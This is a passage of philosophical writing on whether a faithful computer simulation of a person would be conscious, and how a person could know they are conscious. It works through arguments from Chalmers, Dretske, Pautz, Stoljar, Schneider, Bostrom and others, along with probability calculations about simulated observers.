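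This is the reductive functionalism on which C and S imply M because of what "conscious" means. On this view, Simone is conscious, and so is a simulation that contains the same processes. Whether to call less similar systems conscious may be partly a matter of choice, just as biologists can know everything about a virus and still disagree about whether to call it alive. A very coarse simulation of Simone might be a borderline case like this, but an atom-by-atom simulation would clearly be conscious if it contained all the processes that the word refers to.

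Chalmers says that the choice between denying consciousness and redefining it is, at one level, verbal. Frankish makes a similar point about colour. When scientists concluded that colours depend on the mind, they took "green" to refer to whatever property of grass causes people to see it as green, rather than announcing that grass has no colour. Frankish thinks words for felt qualities could be treated in the same way, but he worries that this would cause confusion because people associate them so closely with something non-physical.

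Thomas Nagel objected to an early version of the milder view, proposed by the philosopher David Armstrong. Nagel wrote that if mental words just referred to causal roles, it would be a complete mystery why anyone had ever worried about whether other people have minds. Chalmers also thinks the milder view gets the meaning of "conscious" wrong. He counts it as illusionism under another name, because it denies that anything has what people ordinarily mean by consciousness and then gives the word a new meaning.

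Its supporters can reply that people once meant something more than chemistry by "life", and kept using the word after discovering that there was nothing more. Whether people should also keep using "conscious" depends on how much of what they believe about consciousness has to be true for the word to apply to anything. If someone believes that they are conscious and that their simulation would not be, an illusionist thinks they are wrong about themselves because neither is conscious, while someone who holds the milder view thinks both are conscious and the mistake is about the simulation.

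## How a person could know what an unconscious simulation gets wrong

Someone who rejects both functionalism and illusionism may hold that Simone is conscious and knows it, and that her simulation is not conscious. To defend this, they have to name something that Simone has and the simulation lacks. This is fairly easy, since they could name integrated information or the biology of neurons, and a dualist might name experience. They also have to show that Simone's judgement that she is conscious depends on this thing. If she would have made the same judgement in the same way without it, having it doesn't seem to make her better informed than the simulation.

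### The coincidence argument

This worry leads to the following argument:

1. When I introspect, my judgement depends only on the functional organisation of my brain.
2. My simulation has the same organisation, so it reaches the same judgement when it introspects.
3. I am conscious and my simulation is not.
4. So I would have judged that I was conscious whether or not I was, and I am right only by coincidence.
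5. A judgement that is right only by coincidence is not knowledge.

A horoscope that predicts good news for everyone born in May will be right about a few readers, but none of them knew that good news was coming. According to the argument, my belief that I am conscious is also true only by luck, so I don't know that I am conscious.

Chalmers gives illusionists a version of this argument. Its premises are that something independent of consciousness explains people's intuitions about consciousness, that the intuitions could then be correct only by coincidence, and that their correctness is not a coincidence. It follows that the intuitions are incorrect. Functionalists can use similar reasoning against step 3, because if Simone and her simulation are both conscious, neither needs luck to be right. Anyone who accepts step 3 has to reject another step.

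Step 1 is open to doubt because experience might do in Simone's brain what something else does in the simulation, like the fluid in Block's hydraulic computer. Chalmers calls this view realizationism and thinks it is the most promising view for anyone who believes in consciousness. If he is right, Simone's judgement does depend on her experience, even though the simulation reaches the same judgement by other means.

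There may also be less luck involved than step 4 suggests. Suppose that a law of nature ties consciousness to living neurons. Then everyone whose neurons lead them to judge that they are conscious is right, and will still be right tomorrow. We would still be lucky that our ancestors evolved neurons and not some unconscious material that would have done the same job. If both materials produced the same behaviour, natural selection could not have favoured neurons for the experience they bring. But, as Chalmers points out, beliefs that depend on laws of nature arguably always involve some luck.

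He also mentions a way to remove the luck, based on Hedda Hassel Mørch's view that experiences are by their nature causal powers. On a strong version of this view, only experience could play certain causal roles. This would help Simone, but then an unconscious machine could not be her functional duplicate. Anyone who adopts the view has to say that the computer only represents those roles.

Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, doubts that a physicalist has any troubling luck to explain. Suppose that experiences are carbon-based brain states, and that creatures might have evolved with silicon-based states that played the same role. These creatures would not be conscious and would have only "ersatz-experiences". Pautz compares them to the inhabitants of Twin Earth, an imaginary planet with a liquid that resembles water but has a different chemical composition. When the inhabitants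 talk about "water", they are making true claims about their own liquid rather than false claims about ours. Likewise, a silicon creature that says "I'm having an orange after-image" has a true and justified belief about its ersatz-experience. It seems unremarkable, then, that our own states are carbon-based.

If the simulated Simone is like these creatures, she may get nothing wrong when she says she is conscious, because her word "conscious" refers to states she has. But Pautz's physicalist also accepts that our experiences are no more valuable than ersatz ones, since the physical difference is trivial. A person cannot accept this if they think torturing the simulation would be harmless because nobody would feel it. The difference might not be trivial for an ordinary computer running a program, though, because it differs from a brain in more ways than Pautz's silicon creatures do.

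Pautz thinks that coincidence is a serious problem for people who hold three other views together: experiences are distinct from physical states, they give us reasons by their nature, and only physical events cause physical events. A sweet taste is a reason to go on eating and a rotten one is a reason to stop. Yet the laws connecting brains with experience could have swapped the two. Oranges would then taste like rotten flesh, and people would still eat them eagerly and call them delicious. Or every brain state might have come with the same lukewarm sensation, and people would still talk about sunsets as they do now. Anyone who holds the three views has to explain why we are right about so many particular tastes, colours and aches, as well as why we are right that we are conscious.

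### Dretske's question

The philosopher Fred Dretske raised a similar difficulty without mentioning simulations. In *How Do You Know You Are Not a Zombie?*, he takes for granted that his readers know they are conscious, and asks how they know. By "zombie" he means any human-like creature that is not conscious of anything. He uses zombies only to ask this question, so it does not matter to him whether they are possible.

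Suppose Simone opens the fridge and sees a bottle of beer. She is aware of the bottle, its shape and its colour, all of which would be the same if she closed her eyes. Nothing about the bottle indicates that anybody sees it. The difference between her and a zombie at the same fridge is her awareness of the bottle, which Dretske argues she does not see.

She does know that something changes when she closes her eyes. But Dretske distinguishes two kinds of difference. If she runs a finger over glass and then over sandpaper, she feels the difference between them. She can't feel, in this way, the difference between feeling the glass and not feeling it. If she knows about that difference, she must know in some other way.

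Dretske questions whether being in pain can tell you that you are not a zombie, even though a pain that nobody feels is not a pain. He compares pain to a "crock", his word for a rock that you see. There are no crocks in a world of zombies, so if you are looking at a crock, you are not a zombie. But a crock looks exactly like a rock, so you can't tell from its appearance which it is. Dretske thinks that pain is similar. If we subtract a person's awareness from their pain, we are left with what he calls "protopain", which a zombie could have too. You would still need a way to know that you have a pain and not merely a protopain.

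The comparison depends on a particular theory of sensation. Dretske takes pain to be awareness of a bodily condition, such as injury or stress, so protopain is just that condition. He says protopain has every property we are aware of when we are in pain, except our awareness of it. Many people would deny this. A decayed tooth in an anaesthetised jaw has the injury without the awfulness, and the awfulness seems to be exactly what a person in pain is aware of.

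Dretske considers the suggestion that pain is a kind of awareness rather than an object of awareness, and that we detect it by introspection. He agrees that people know their own minds by introspection, but thinks this only names their way of knowing. Simone, for example, knows that there is beer in the fridge because she sees something that looks like a beer bottle. Dretske finds no inner object whose look would let him know in the same way that he is having an experience. Saying that he is aware *that* he is having one only restates the knowledge he wants to explain.

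### Evidence and explanation

The most natural reply is that one's own consciousness is simply evident. Dretske objects that "we can't do epistemology by stamping our feet," but a more careful version of the reply may work.

Stoljar, in *Knowledge of Perception*, restates Dretske's problem as an "evidence argument", using the example of a father watching his son do somersaults:

1. If the father knows that he is watching his son, the question of how he knows must have an answer.
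2. The answer must be a proposition that he is aware of and that supports the claim that he is watching.
3. There is no such proposition. That the boy is doing somersaults is terrible evidence that his father is watching.

Stoljar replies that "How do you know?" can be a request for evidence or for an explanation. He adapts an example from J. L. Austin, about someone who says there is a bittern, a kind of heron, at the bottom of the garden. Asked how they know, the speaker could answer "From the booming noise", which gives evidence, or "I was brought up in the fens", which helps to explain how they can recognise a bittern. The second answer could be the correct explanation even if the speaker had forgotten where they grew up.

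If someone asks the father for evidence, he can only repeat that he is watching his son, and Stoljar thinks there need not be anything more to say. There is still an explanation of how he knows, which is that he is watching his son, has asked himself whether he is, understands the question and is not distracted. Stoljar adds that a rational person in his situation is required to know the answer, much as someone who believes "p" and "if p then q" is required to believe "q". The requirement has exceptions, and it may not apply, for example, to someone whose doctors have convinced them that they are blind.

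Extending this from seeing to consciousness in general gives Simone an advantage. She and her simulation both understand the question and reason equally well, but only Simone is conscious, so only her knowledge has this explanation. A supporter of the coincidence argument will object that Simone's consciousness contributes nothing to the explanation, because the simulation reaches the same answer without being conscious.

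Some Buddhist and Hindu philosophers have held that awareness is self-luminous. They compare it to a lamp, which lights up the things around it and needs no second lamp to be seen. On this view, Simone has a constant background sense of being aware, like the faint sense she may have of the chair beneath her before she pays attention to it. She could then know about her awareness even if Dretske is right that she cannot find it among the things she looks at. But her simulation would describe the same background sense. Self-luminous awareness would give Simone something the simulation lacks, but the view doesn't explain how that awareness affects what she says.

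In *How I know I am not a Zombie*, Grundmann tries to answer Dretske with Dretske's own theory of knowledge. On that theory, knowledge depends on information, and a signal carries the information that something is so if the signal would not have occurred otherwise. The only case that matters is the nearest possible world in which the thing is not so, meaning the one most like ours. Dretske also holds that brain states get their meaning from history. A state in a frog's brain means that a fly is passing because similar states, set off by flies, once helped the frog's ancestors catch them. Grundmann points out that without this history the state would not have its present functional role, which is to make the frog snap. That role therefore carries the information that the state means something, and an animal that has thoughts contains the information that it has them.

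Lightning might strike a swamp and produce an exact duplicate of a person, with the same functional roles but no history. On this theory, the duplicate would therefore have no thoughts. Grundmann answers that a world where this happens is too distant from ours to matter. But his reply concerns zombies with no mental life, and he defends only the knowledge that one has a mind. An unconscious simulation of Simone has her functional organisation by design. If such simulations were common, that organisation would no longer carry the information that whoever has it is conscious.

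### The paradox of phenomenal judgement

Chalmers calls the problem that his zombie twin raises "the paradox of phenomenal judgement". Consciousness seems irrelevant to explaining what he says about consciousness. *Property Dualism, Epistemic Normativity and the Limits of Naturalism* (2013), a blog post, quotes his remark that this irrelevance "seems to raise real problems" for second- and third-order judgements. A first-order judgement is about the world, such as "that tomato is red". A second-order judgement is about an experience, such as "I am having a red experience", and a third-order judgement is about experience in general, such as "it is strange that anyone has experiences". Few people would mind if science could explain, without mentioning experience, why they call a tomato red, but they mind more when the judgement is about experience itself.

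Chalmers's first answer was that having an experience justifies the belief that one has it. Dretske objects in a footnote that this does not explain how the experience makes anyone aware of having it. In *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (2003), Chalmers calls his earlier discussion "at best suboptimal" and gives a fuller answer, according to which an experience can be part of the belief about it.

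Chalmers uses Frank Jackson's example of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen black, white and grey. When she first sees a tomato, she attends to her experience and thinks that it is like *this*. He writes her belief as E = R, where E refers to whatever quality she is attending to and R is her new concept of what that quality is like. He compares R to a slot that the quality itself fills. Similarly, a paint shop's card might read "this colour" beside a glued-on sample. The sample is part of the card's meaning, and without it the card would not specify any colour.

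Chalmers then imagines Inverted Mary, a functional duplicate of Mary who sees green where Mary sees red. Inverted Mary says the same words for the same functional reasons, but she has a different belief because it is about a different quality. If this is right, a person's functional organisation doesn't settle what they believe about their own experience.

A belief of this kind cannot be false, because the experience it describes is part of it. Chalmers admits that few beliefs are like this. When people say they are in pain, they usually apply a concept they already had, and they can be wrong. For example, someone who expects a burn may briefly mistake a cold touch for a hot one. A belief that cannot be false can also be unjustified, as when someone believes a mathematical truth because of a guess. According to Chalmers, Mary's belief is justified by her acquaintance with the quality, a direct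 relation that people have to their own experiences and to nothing else in the physical world around them. He thinks it is a short step from there to "I am conscious".

Chalmers uses this account to answer an argument by the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker that resembles the one about Chalmers's zombie twin. Its premise is that an unconscious twin would share a person's beliefs about experience, and its conclusion is that the person's beliefs are no better justified than the twin's. Shoemaker's original argument was about functional duplicates, so it applies directly to an unconscious simulation. Chalmers denies that the twin has the same beliefs, because nothing fills the slot in the twin's concept. He adds that the twin has no experience to serve as evidence.

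Chalmers thinks that the simulated Simone would be conscious, but someone who disagrees can still use his reply. Their response to the parity principle should then depend on what "the same judgement" means. If it means a state with the same causes and effects, they can reject the principle, because only Simone's judgement is supported by an experience. If it means a belief with the same content, they can accept the principle and add that it never applies to an unconscious simulation. In either case, Simone can know that she is conscious.

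Chalmers concedes that this reply works for beliefs but not for intuitions, by which he means tendencies to make judgments and reports, insofar as science can explain those tendencies without mentioning consciousness. Simone would have said "I am conscious" even if the slot had been empty. It is therefore still a coincidence that her words match her belief, unless experience helps to produce them, as realizationists think.

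The simulation would also claim that its own slot was full. Chalmers grants that people can be wrong about whether they have this special kind of belief. But he thinks acquaintance with an experience can let someone rule out every possibility in which it is absent, even if they cannot prove they are acquainted with it. On this view, Simone could rule these out without first finding out how her knowledge works. Dretske would presumably reply that this doesn't answer his question, which was how such knowledge works.

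### Whether an unconscious simulation believes anything

All of this assumes that an unconscious simulation has beliefs of some sort. Chalmers says this is by no means obvious, because nobody understands well what makes a state a belief, and having beliefs may require a capacity for consciousness.

If belief requires consciousness, the simulated Simone is not wrong about anything. Her "I am conscious" is like a parrot's "good morning". The parrot is not mistaken, so it would be odd to worry about making the same mistake. But on this view the simulation could also repair a sink, notice that it had used the wrong washer and win an argument about tax law without believing anything. Many people will find it easier to say that it believes the washer is the wrong size, but they may then find it hard to explain why "I am conscious" does not express a belief too.

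A person who denies that the simulation has beliefs still may not be able to show that they are conscious. The simplest argument is that zombies have no beliefs, so anyone who believes they are not a zombie must be right. Dretske replies that this shows only that the person has beliefs. Anyone who believes "I have beliefs" must be right, but someone could believe "I have experiences" and be wrong, at least if belief without experience is possible.

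Chalmers prefers an intermediate position on Zombie Mary, the unconscious twin of the colour scientist. If she has beliefs at all, the one she forms on seeing a tomato is probably empty. She may learn to pick out red things and may think she has learned what red is like, but she does not come to know any new proposition.

When someone blind from birth says "I see red", they mean roughly what the people around them mean, so we understand the claim and know that it is false. Similarly, if the simulated Simone lives among conscious people and has learned her words from them, her claim "I am conscious" could be false rather than meaningless. She would then share the original Simone's everyday belief that she is conscious, which Simone expresses without attending to any particular experience. She would still lack the belief that Simone forms when she attends to a pain and thinks that it feels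 like *this*.

### The dreamer

Not everyone will accept Chalmers's theory of belief, but there is a simpler objection to Q, the premise that if I know that I am conscious, a simulation that uses the same process knows that it is conscious too. Suppose a man dreams that he is at work, wonders whether he is awake and decides that he obviously is. The next morning, at work, he wonders again and gives the same answer. Most people would say that he now knows he is awake, although he was wrong the night before. Similarly, a sober driver can know that she is sober even though drunk drivers also say they are sober.

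Dreamers usually have experiences, so the dreamer is wrong about being awake but not about being conscious. The example still shows that a person can know something even if they would have believed it in a situation where it was false.

A defender of Q can answer that the man did not use the same process both times. While he dreamed, he could not see his surroundings, his memory was patchy, and it did not bother him that the office was also his old school. When he woke up, his senses and memory recovered and helped produce his judgement, so being awake changed how he judged. Simone's consciousness makes no such difference, since the simulation's memory and attention work exactly as hers do.

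We can remove this difference by imagining a perfect dream, in which the dreamer's brain goes through the same states as the waking man's. The reasoning behind Q would then imply that the waking man does not know he is awake, because the dreamer reaches the same judgement in the same way and is wrong. Few people would accept that conclusion merely because a perfect dream is possible. They might say that the waking man knows because he really sees his desk, while the dreamer sees nothing. A defender of Q then has to explain why the reasoning fails for being awake but works for being conscious.

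The waking man's advantage comes from the desk, which is outside his head and affects what happens inside it. Simone's advantage over her simulation would have to come from her experience. If she is acquainted with her experience, that could help her to know about it, as seeing the desk helps him to know about the desk. But the desk causes the man's judgement, so the example gives no reason to think that something could help a person to know without affecting how they judge.

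### Sensitivity and safety

Two common tests for knowledge can make this disagreement more exact. Grundmann describes Robert Nozick's theory, on which knowledge is true belief that is both sensitive and stable. A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it if it were false, and stable if they would still hold it if conditions were slightly different.

Simone's belief that she is conscious is sensitive if she would not hold it were she not conscious. In the nearest possible world where she is not conscious, she is probably in a deep sleep or under anaesthetic, rather than a computer program. She would then not be judging anything, so her belief is sensitive.

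Her belief that she is not an unconscious simulation is not sensitive, because if she were one, she would still say that she was not. But if she is conscious, it follows that she is not an unconscious simulation. So by the test of sensitivity, she can know that she is conscious without knowing something that obviously follows from it. Dretske accepts results like this. Grundmann illustrates them with a man who sees a table. The man's experience carries the information that there is a table, which rules out his being a brain in a vat that only seems to see one. Yet his experience doesn't carry the information that he isn't such a brain. Many philosophers regard such results as a reason to reject the test.

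Simone's belief that she is conscious may also have passed too easily. A clinical thermometer stuck at 37 degrees gives no false readings while it is in a drawer, but this does not make it a good thermometer. Similarly, Simone's lack of false judgements under anaesthetic is little evidence of how well she introspects. A stricter test is whether she would still judge that she is conscious if she introspected in the usual way without being conscious. If simulations are unconscious, the simulated Simone shows that she would, because it judges that it is conscious.

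Safety is a different condition. A judgement is safe if the person could not easily have been wrong in making it, meaning that they are right in all the nearby possible worlds where they make it in the same way. Nobody has simulated a whole human brain faithfully, so there are no nearby worlds in which a machine reaches Simone's judgement by her process and gets it wrong. Her judgement is therefore safe even if a simulation would be unconscious.

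The table assumes that simulations would be unconscious and that two systems use the same method if they carry out the same functional process.

| Judgement | Sensitive? | Sensitive with the method kept the same? | Safe while no simulations exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am conscious | Yes | No | Yes |
| I am not an unconscious simulation | No | No | Yes |

The tests disagree because sensitivity depends on what would happen if the judgement were false, however unlikely that is, while safety depends on whether there was a real risk of judging falsely. An unconscious simulation that nobody will ever build should therefore trouble someone who relies on the strict version of sensitivity, but someone who relies on safety has no reason to worry until such machines exist.

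Even then, safety can give strange results. Imagine a clinic that secretly replaces half of its sleeping patients with unconscious simulations, which wake up in simulated bedrooms. Simone is not replaced, and the next morning she judges that she is conscious. She is right, but a machine in her place could easily have made the same judgement wrongly, so by this test she does not know that she is conscious. It is hard to believe that what happened to other patients could deprive her of this knowledge. One could reply that Simone was never in danger of being wrong, because if the clinic had chosen her, she would have been dead and the mistake would have been the machine's. But then her judgement would be safe however many such machines there were, and we could not use the test to assess how good her introspection is.

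Supporters of acquaintance can reject the assumption behind the table. If Simone's method includes attending to an actual experience, neither her simulation nor any other unconscious system uses it. She therefore cannot use the method and be wrong, so her judgement passes every test, including in the clinic. A functionalist will object that this description of the method assumes what Simone was supposed to show. The supporter of acquaintance can answer that a purely functional description assumes the opposite.

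A belief can pass both tests without being knowledge. Suppose a man believes on a hunch that his body contains potassium. Nobody could live without potassium, so he could not have held this belief if it had been false. The belief is both sensitive and safe, but it is still a hunch. Dretske makes this point about any physical condition that is necessary for life, and concludes that knowledge also requires grounds. Simone therefore needs grounds for her judgement even if she could never have been wrong. Her words and confidence can't be those grounds, because the simulation has the same ones. If the simulation is unconscious, the only grounds she has that it lacks are her experiences.

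## What to believe while the question is open, and what could settle it

If Simone knows from her experience that she is conscious, she can be certain of C without knowing anything about computers. She may also be confident of S, because she has no reason to think that her neurons do anything a program could not reproduce. She can't infer from either belief whether her simulation would be conscious. She still has to decide how confident to be about M, and that confidence has to fit with her other beliefs.

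Degrees of belief are consistent if they obey the laws of probability. Suppose Simone gives C a probability of 1 and S a probability of 0.9, and thinks that if a computer could simulate her brain, the simulation would be as likely to be conscious as not. Three cases then cover everything she considers possible.

| Case | Probability | Is the parity principle true? |
|---|---|---|
| A computer could simulate her brain, and the simulation is conscious | 0.45 | Yes |
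| A computer could simulate her brain, and the simulation is not conscious | 0.45 | No |
| No computer could simulate her brain | 0.10 | Yes, because it does not apply |

The probabilities add up to 1, so her opinions are coherent. They also commit her to a probability of only 0.55 for the parity principle. If she were 95% sure of that principle, she could give the middle case at most 0.05 and would have to give M at least 0.85. The same arithmetic applies to Q, the corresponding premise about knowledge, if she is certain that she knows she is conscious.

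The rest of this section takes S for granted, so that M starts at 0.5.

### What the simulation's reports are worth

Suppose engineers run the simulation and it says that it is conscious. As with Alexander's zombies, the report is evidence for M only if it is more likely when M is true than when M is false. A faithful simulation would be equally likely to give it either way. If the original Simone would say "yes" with a probability of 0.99, so would a simulation of her, whether or not it was conscious. The probability of M therefore stays at 0.5, even if the simulation writes a moving poem about grief or begs the engineers not to switch it off.

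In practice, nobody can guarantee that a simulation is faithful. Suppose Simone is 80% sure that the engineers got it right, and thinks a botched copy would say "yes" only half the time. A "yes" then raises her confidence that the copy is faithful to 89%, while a "no" lowers it to about 7%. If a botched copy has no chance of being conscious, the "yes" also raises the probability that this machine is conscious from 40% to 44%. But the probability of M doesn't change, because M is about faithful simulations.

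If the simulation kept saying "no" after the engineers had checked every simulated neuron against the original, Simone should begin to doubt S. The program would be missing something that leads her to say "yes". It might be a detail inside the neurons, which a finer-grained simulation could include, or a process that no program can reproduce. The "no" would not show that a faithful simulation lacks consciousness, since this one would not be faithful.

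The philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner have proposed a way to make a machine's reports more informative. *Susan Schneider’s Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel 2020) describes and criticises their proposal. An AI learns to converse without access to the internet and with very little information about consciousness. Questioners then ask it, for example, whether it could survive the permanent deletion of its program. Most people easily understand ideas such as life after death, and even young children can follow a film in which two characters swap bodies. Schneider and Turner think that if the AI understands these ideas as readily as people do, it is probably drawing on its own experience.

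Udell and Schwitzgebel reply that each answer will also have a mechanical explanation, so someone who already doubted that such a mechanism could be conscious has no reason to stop doubting when the machine passes. This objection is even stronger for a brain simulation. If engineers simulated a child who had never heard of souls, the simulated child would come up with the idea of a soul as often as the real child would. Passing the test would be evidence that the simulation was faithful, which is a separate question from M.

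### One person and nine simulations

The simulation's reports cannot change the probability of M, but Simone's own consciousness might. Suppose she learns that ten systems, one brain and nine simulations, are in exactly her present functional state. All ten seem to see the same room, seem to remember the same childhood and judge that they are conscious. Simone cannot tell which one she is. She still gives M a probability of 0.5, so she thinks it equally likely that all nine simulations are conscious and that none is.

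If her only evidence is the judgement that all ten make, she has a one in ten chance of being the brain. She is certainly conscious if M is true, but if M is false, she is conscious only if she is the brain. So the probability that she is conscious is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55

Now suppose that her consciousness is evidence about M, and that she might have been any of the ten, conscious or not. She would be ten times as likely to be conscious if M is true as if M is false. The probability of M therefore rises to 0.5 / 0.55, or about 0.91, and the probability that she is a simulation is nine tenths of that, or about 0.82.

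Finally, suppose that she could only have been one of the conscious systems. If M is false, the brain is the only candidate, so even then she was bound to find herself conscious. Her being conscious is therefore no evidence about M. The probability of M stays at 0.5, and the probability that she is a simulation is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45.

| What Simone assumes | She is conscious | M is true | She is a simulation |
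|---|---|---|---|
| Her judgement is her only evidence | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Her consciousness is evidence, and all ten are candidates | 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Only conscious systems are candidates | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The figure of 0.55 quantifies the worry that only a shared process assures Simone that she is conscious. Anyone certain of C has to reject the assumption behind that figure and then decide whether they could have been an unconscious simulation. The answer to that question alone accounts for the difference between 0.91 and 0.50.

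Counting only conscious systems follows from what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption: you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which contains everyone you might have been. Schneider and Olum (2013), in *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class*, define an observer as any conscious agent, so an unconscious simulation does not count. Counting all ten gives the same numbers as a rival rule, the self-indication assumption, which favours hypotheses with more observers. Bostrom rejects that rule, but Olum has defended it elsewhere.

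A hospital example makes the rival rule attractive, but Simone's case seems different. A doctor anaesthetises ten patients and tosses a coin. If it lands heads, all ten will wake, and if it lands tails, only one, chosen at random, will. A patient who wakes should be about 91% sure that it landed heads, since after tails they would probably still be asleep. Each patient was already a person before the coin landed and might have failed to wake, whereas an unconscious simulation has never been anyone. If there is nothing it is like to be that machine, it is hard to see how Simone could have been it.

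Counting all ten also means that the probability of M rises with the number of simulations. With n simulations it is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so 998 simulations would make it 0.999. If Simone could not tell whether she was a simulation, a company could convince her that its machines were conscious just by running more of them, without anyone examining one. This odd consequence seems a good reason to count only conscious systems, though defenders of the rival rule accept consequences of this kind.

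Schneider and Olum imagine copying a person's brain state into 100 simulations overnight. They say that in the morning this person should think the odds are 100 to 1 that they are a simulation, which assumes that the simulations are conscious. Someone who gives M a probability of 0.5 and counts only conscious systems should put the chance that they are a simulation at just under one half, and adding more copies would never raise it above one half.

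The number of systems is also unclear. Tandem Computers built machines that performed every calculation twice for reliability. If the nine simulations ran on machines like these, there might be eighteen simulated observers. The chance that Simone is a simulation would then rise from 0.45 to 0.47 because of a choice made only to keep the hardware reliable.

Schneider and Olum show that counting identical simulations as a single observer also causes problems. Suppose there are ten groups of 100 identical simulations, and each group bets on a different horse in a ten-horse race. If each group counts as one observer, each has a one in ten chance of winning. After the race, the program makes an unnoticeable change to each simulation in the winning group, so that they all differ. By this count, there are now 100 winners and nine losers, and every simulation should be 92% confident that it has won,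 even before it hears the result.

Schneider and Olum therefore count duplicates separately, but they find no clear reason to exclude a second computer that only copies the states of the first, or even a magnetic tape that stores them. Kanai and Ma's condition would exclude the tape, because changing one recorded state has no effect on the states recorded after it. Without such a condition, someone who accepts M may have to take seriously the possibility that they are a tape.

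### From "I am conscious" to "I am not simulated"

Bostrom has also argued that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations become able to simulate large numbers of people like their ancestors, almost none of those that can do so want to, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. He assumes that a computer running a suitable program would be conscious. *We are not living in a simulation*, a LessWrong post, attacks that assumption and concludes that we are not simulated. In its simplest form, the reasoning is:

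1. I am conscious.
2. No computer simulation of a person is conscious.
3. So I am not a computer simulation.

The conclusion follows. The writer defends the claim that simulations are unconscious by comparing simulated experience to simulated gravity, much as Tononi and Koch do with their simulated star. The writer allows that a computer could help produce experience if it controlled millions of tiny spark plugs, arranged like the connections in a brain, and fired them in the right order, but holds that merely calculating which plugs should fire would not be enough.

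Someone who is only fairly sure that simulations are unconscious may get less reassurance from this argument than they expect. Suppose that Simone, in the case with ten systems, starts out 90% sure that simulations are unconscious, so she gives M a probability of 0.1. If only conscious systems are candidates, the chance that she is a simulation is 0.09. But if all ten are candidates, the fact that she is conscious raises the probability of M to 0.53, and the chance that she is a simulation is 0.47.

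It is also hard to explain how the writer knows that they are conscious. If simulations are unconscious, a simulation of the writer would publish the same post and be wrong in its first step. The writer considers a related worry, that a silicon mind might have experiences but the wrong ones, and answers, "I know my qualia are right because they make sense". On a scorching day, the writer feels hot, goes indoors and can explain why. With a computer chip's qualia, the writer might feel purple instead and couldn't explain going indoors.

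But a perfect simulation would give the same explanation as the original, that it went indoors because it felt hot. If a purple feeling stopped it from saying so, the simulation would not be perfect. One reader replied similarly that a simulated person would notice nothing odd because they would not know what having a real brain feels like.

Another reader suggested replacing "qualia" with "really good poems" throughout the argument. A sonnet is the same sonnet whatever it is written in, so a simulation could produce one. The writer answered that an abstract resemblance is not always enough, since two apples match a brain's two hemispheres in number but could not replace them. Functionalists can agree, because the apples share almost none of the brain's causal organisation. The poem example does not settle the matter either, because the two sides disagree about whether experience, like a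 poem, can be the same in different media.

A different argument for the same conclusion comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's work on brains in vats. If Simone has only ever lived in a simulated world, her word "computer" refers to the simulated computers she has met there. She is not running on one of those, so her sentence "I am a computer simulation" would be false. Schneider and Olum reply that this difference in meaning would not help her, because it depends on external facts she cannot detect. They add that if someone copied her into a computer last night, her words presumably still mean this morning what they meant before.

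Someone can therefore conclude that they are not simulated if they have independent grounds for believing that they are conscious and that a simulation would not be. This argument will not help a person who worries that they are an unconscious simulation, because they already doubt that they are conscious. It also does not rule out every kind of illusion. The writer grants that a real brain in a vat could receive false signals, as in *The Matrix*, and would be conscious.

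### The chip test

Susan Schneider has also proposed that people could look to their own experience for evidence about whether silicon can support consciousness. In her chip test, surgeons temporarily suppress a small part of someone's brain and have a silicon chip take over its function while the person introspects. If some of the person's experience has disappeared, they say so and the surgeons stop. Otherwise the surgeons go on to the next part. The test succeeds if chips replace the whole brain and the person never notices a loss. One failure would prove little, since the chip might be badly made, but a long series of failures would suggest that silicon is the wrong material for consciousness.

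Chalmers imagined a similar procedure in his argument about fading qualia, but Schneider treats it as an experiment that someone might carry out. She trusts what people say about their experience when only a small part of their brain has been replaced, but not when the whole brain is silicon, because then the person may be unconscious.

Udell and Schwitzgebel argue that this combination is unstable, which is also Schwitzgebel's objection to the fading qualia argument. Some philosophers hold that genuine introspection always contains the experience it is about. If they doubt that the all-silicon person is introspecting, they should also doubt that someone whose brain is 90% silicon is. Others hold that introspection is a fallible way of gathering information about one's own mind. They should worry that it goes wrong when a chip supplies the information. Replacing the brain gradually does not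 remove either doubt, and people sometimes make mistakes more easily when they are led into them gradually.

Udell and Schwitzgebel imagine a brain in which one part handles introspection by sending queries to other regions, including one that normally produces the experience of thirst. Surgeons replace that region with a chip that answers every query as the neurons would have. When the person introspects, the chip returns the usual signal, and they conclude that they still feel thirsty. They would conclude this whether or not the chip supported any experience of thirst.

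The chip test therefore measures whether a chip sends the rest of the brain the signals that the neurons used to send. Using it to test for consciousness requires assuming that introspection would detect a loss of experience even if those signals stayed the same. People who doubt that silicon can be conscious have little reason to accept this assumption, and people who already think it can don't need the test. Udell and Schwitzgebel call this the "audience problem". They think the test could still be useful to someone who believes that consciousness depends on a particular kind of organisation, such as feedback between regions, because gradual replacement might reveal that a chip lacked it.

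Schneider expects that real chips will differ from neurons in very fine detail, so a patient might well report that the colours around them had faded. This would show that the chips had failed to reproduce something that affects what people say about their experience, so they would not be faithful in the sense that S requires, and M would remain open. With faithful chips, the patient would report no change whether or not M was true. Reconnecting the neurons and asking the patient again would not help, because the restored brain would have whatever memories the simulation had formed, as in Shanahan's story about Tononi.

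The patient might still learn something that nobody else could. If people are directly acquainted with their own experience, and silicon brains are conscious, a patient with a silicon brain can know from their own case that silicon supports consciousness. If silicon brains are not conscious, the patient would not discover this by having one. The patient's family and doctors would have only the patient's report, which would be the same in both cases.

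### The unfolding argument

Psychologists can study consciousness without replacing anyone's neurons. For example, they flash an arrow on a screen and follow it with a second image, which can stop people from seeing the arrow. They then compare brain activity when people report seeing the arrow and when they don't. A theory that explained many such results might also help us work out whether a simulated brain would be conscious.

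Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, contend that this method cannot support theories on which consciousness depends on how a system's parts interact, independently of what the system does. One of their targets is integrated information theory. Another is Lamme's recurrent processing theory, according to which people consciously see something only when signals travel back from later stages of visual processing to earlier ones. The argument has four premises:

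1. Scientists study consciousness with physical measurements, and these ultimately rely on people's reports.
2. For any network with feedback loops, there is a network without them that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell two such networks apart without examining their internal workings.
4. Scientists cannot assume in advance that certain internal workings indicate consciousness, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

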